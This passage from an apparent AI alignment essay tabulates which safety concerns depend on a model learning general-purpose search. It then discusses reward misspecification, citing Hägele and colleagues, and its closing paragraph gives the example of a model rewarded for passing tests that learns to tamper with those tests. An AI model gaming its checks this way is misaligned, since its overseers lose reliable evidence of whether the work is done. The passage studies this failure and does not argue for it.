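| Researchers could redirect a system by changing one goal | Yes. It needs one goal that controls most behavior, though not necessarily search |
| Correcting one failure will correct similar ones | Yes. It is more likely if a shared procedure caused them |
| A system with a wrong goal will get around unfamiliar obstacles | Partly. General-purpose search makes this more likely, but good control or recombined heuristics might be enough |
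| Ability could increase suddenly | Partly. Learning search is one route, and adding search from outside is another |
| A capable system can cause serious harm | No |
| Good behavior in training may not last after a distribution shift | No. Heuristics can misfire, and a search can pursue the wrong goal |
| Rewarding the wrong behavior is dangerous | No. Training can build either mechanism around the reward it gives |

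Hägele and colleagues also emphasize mistakes in the reward. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers intended. More capable models may close the first gap, but they will then pursue a badly chosen objective more reliably. For instance, rewarding code for passing tests may produce a model that tampers with the tests, whether it found that trick by comparing plans or learned it as a habit.
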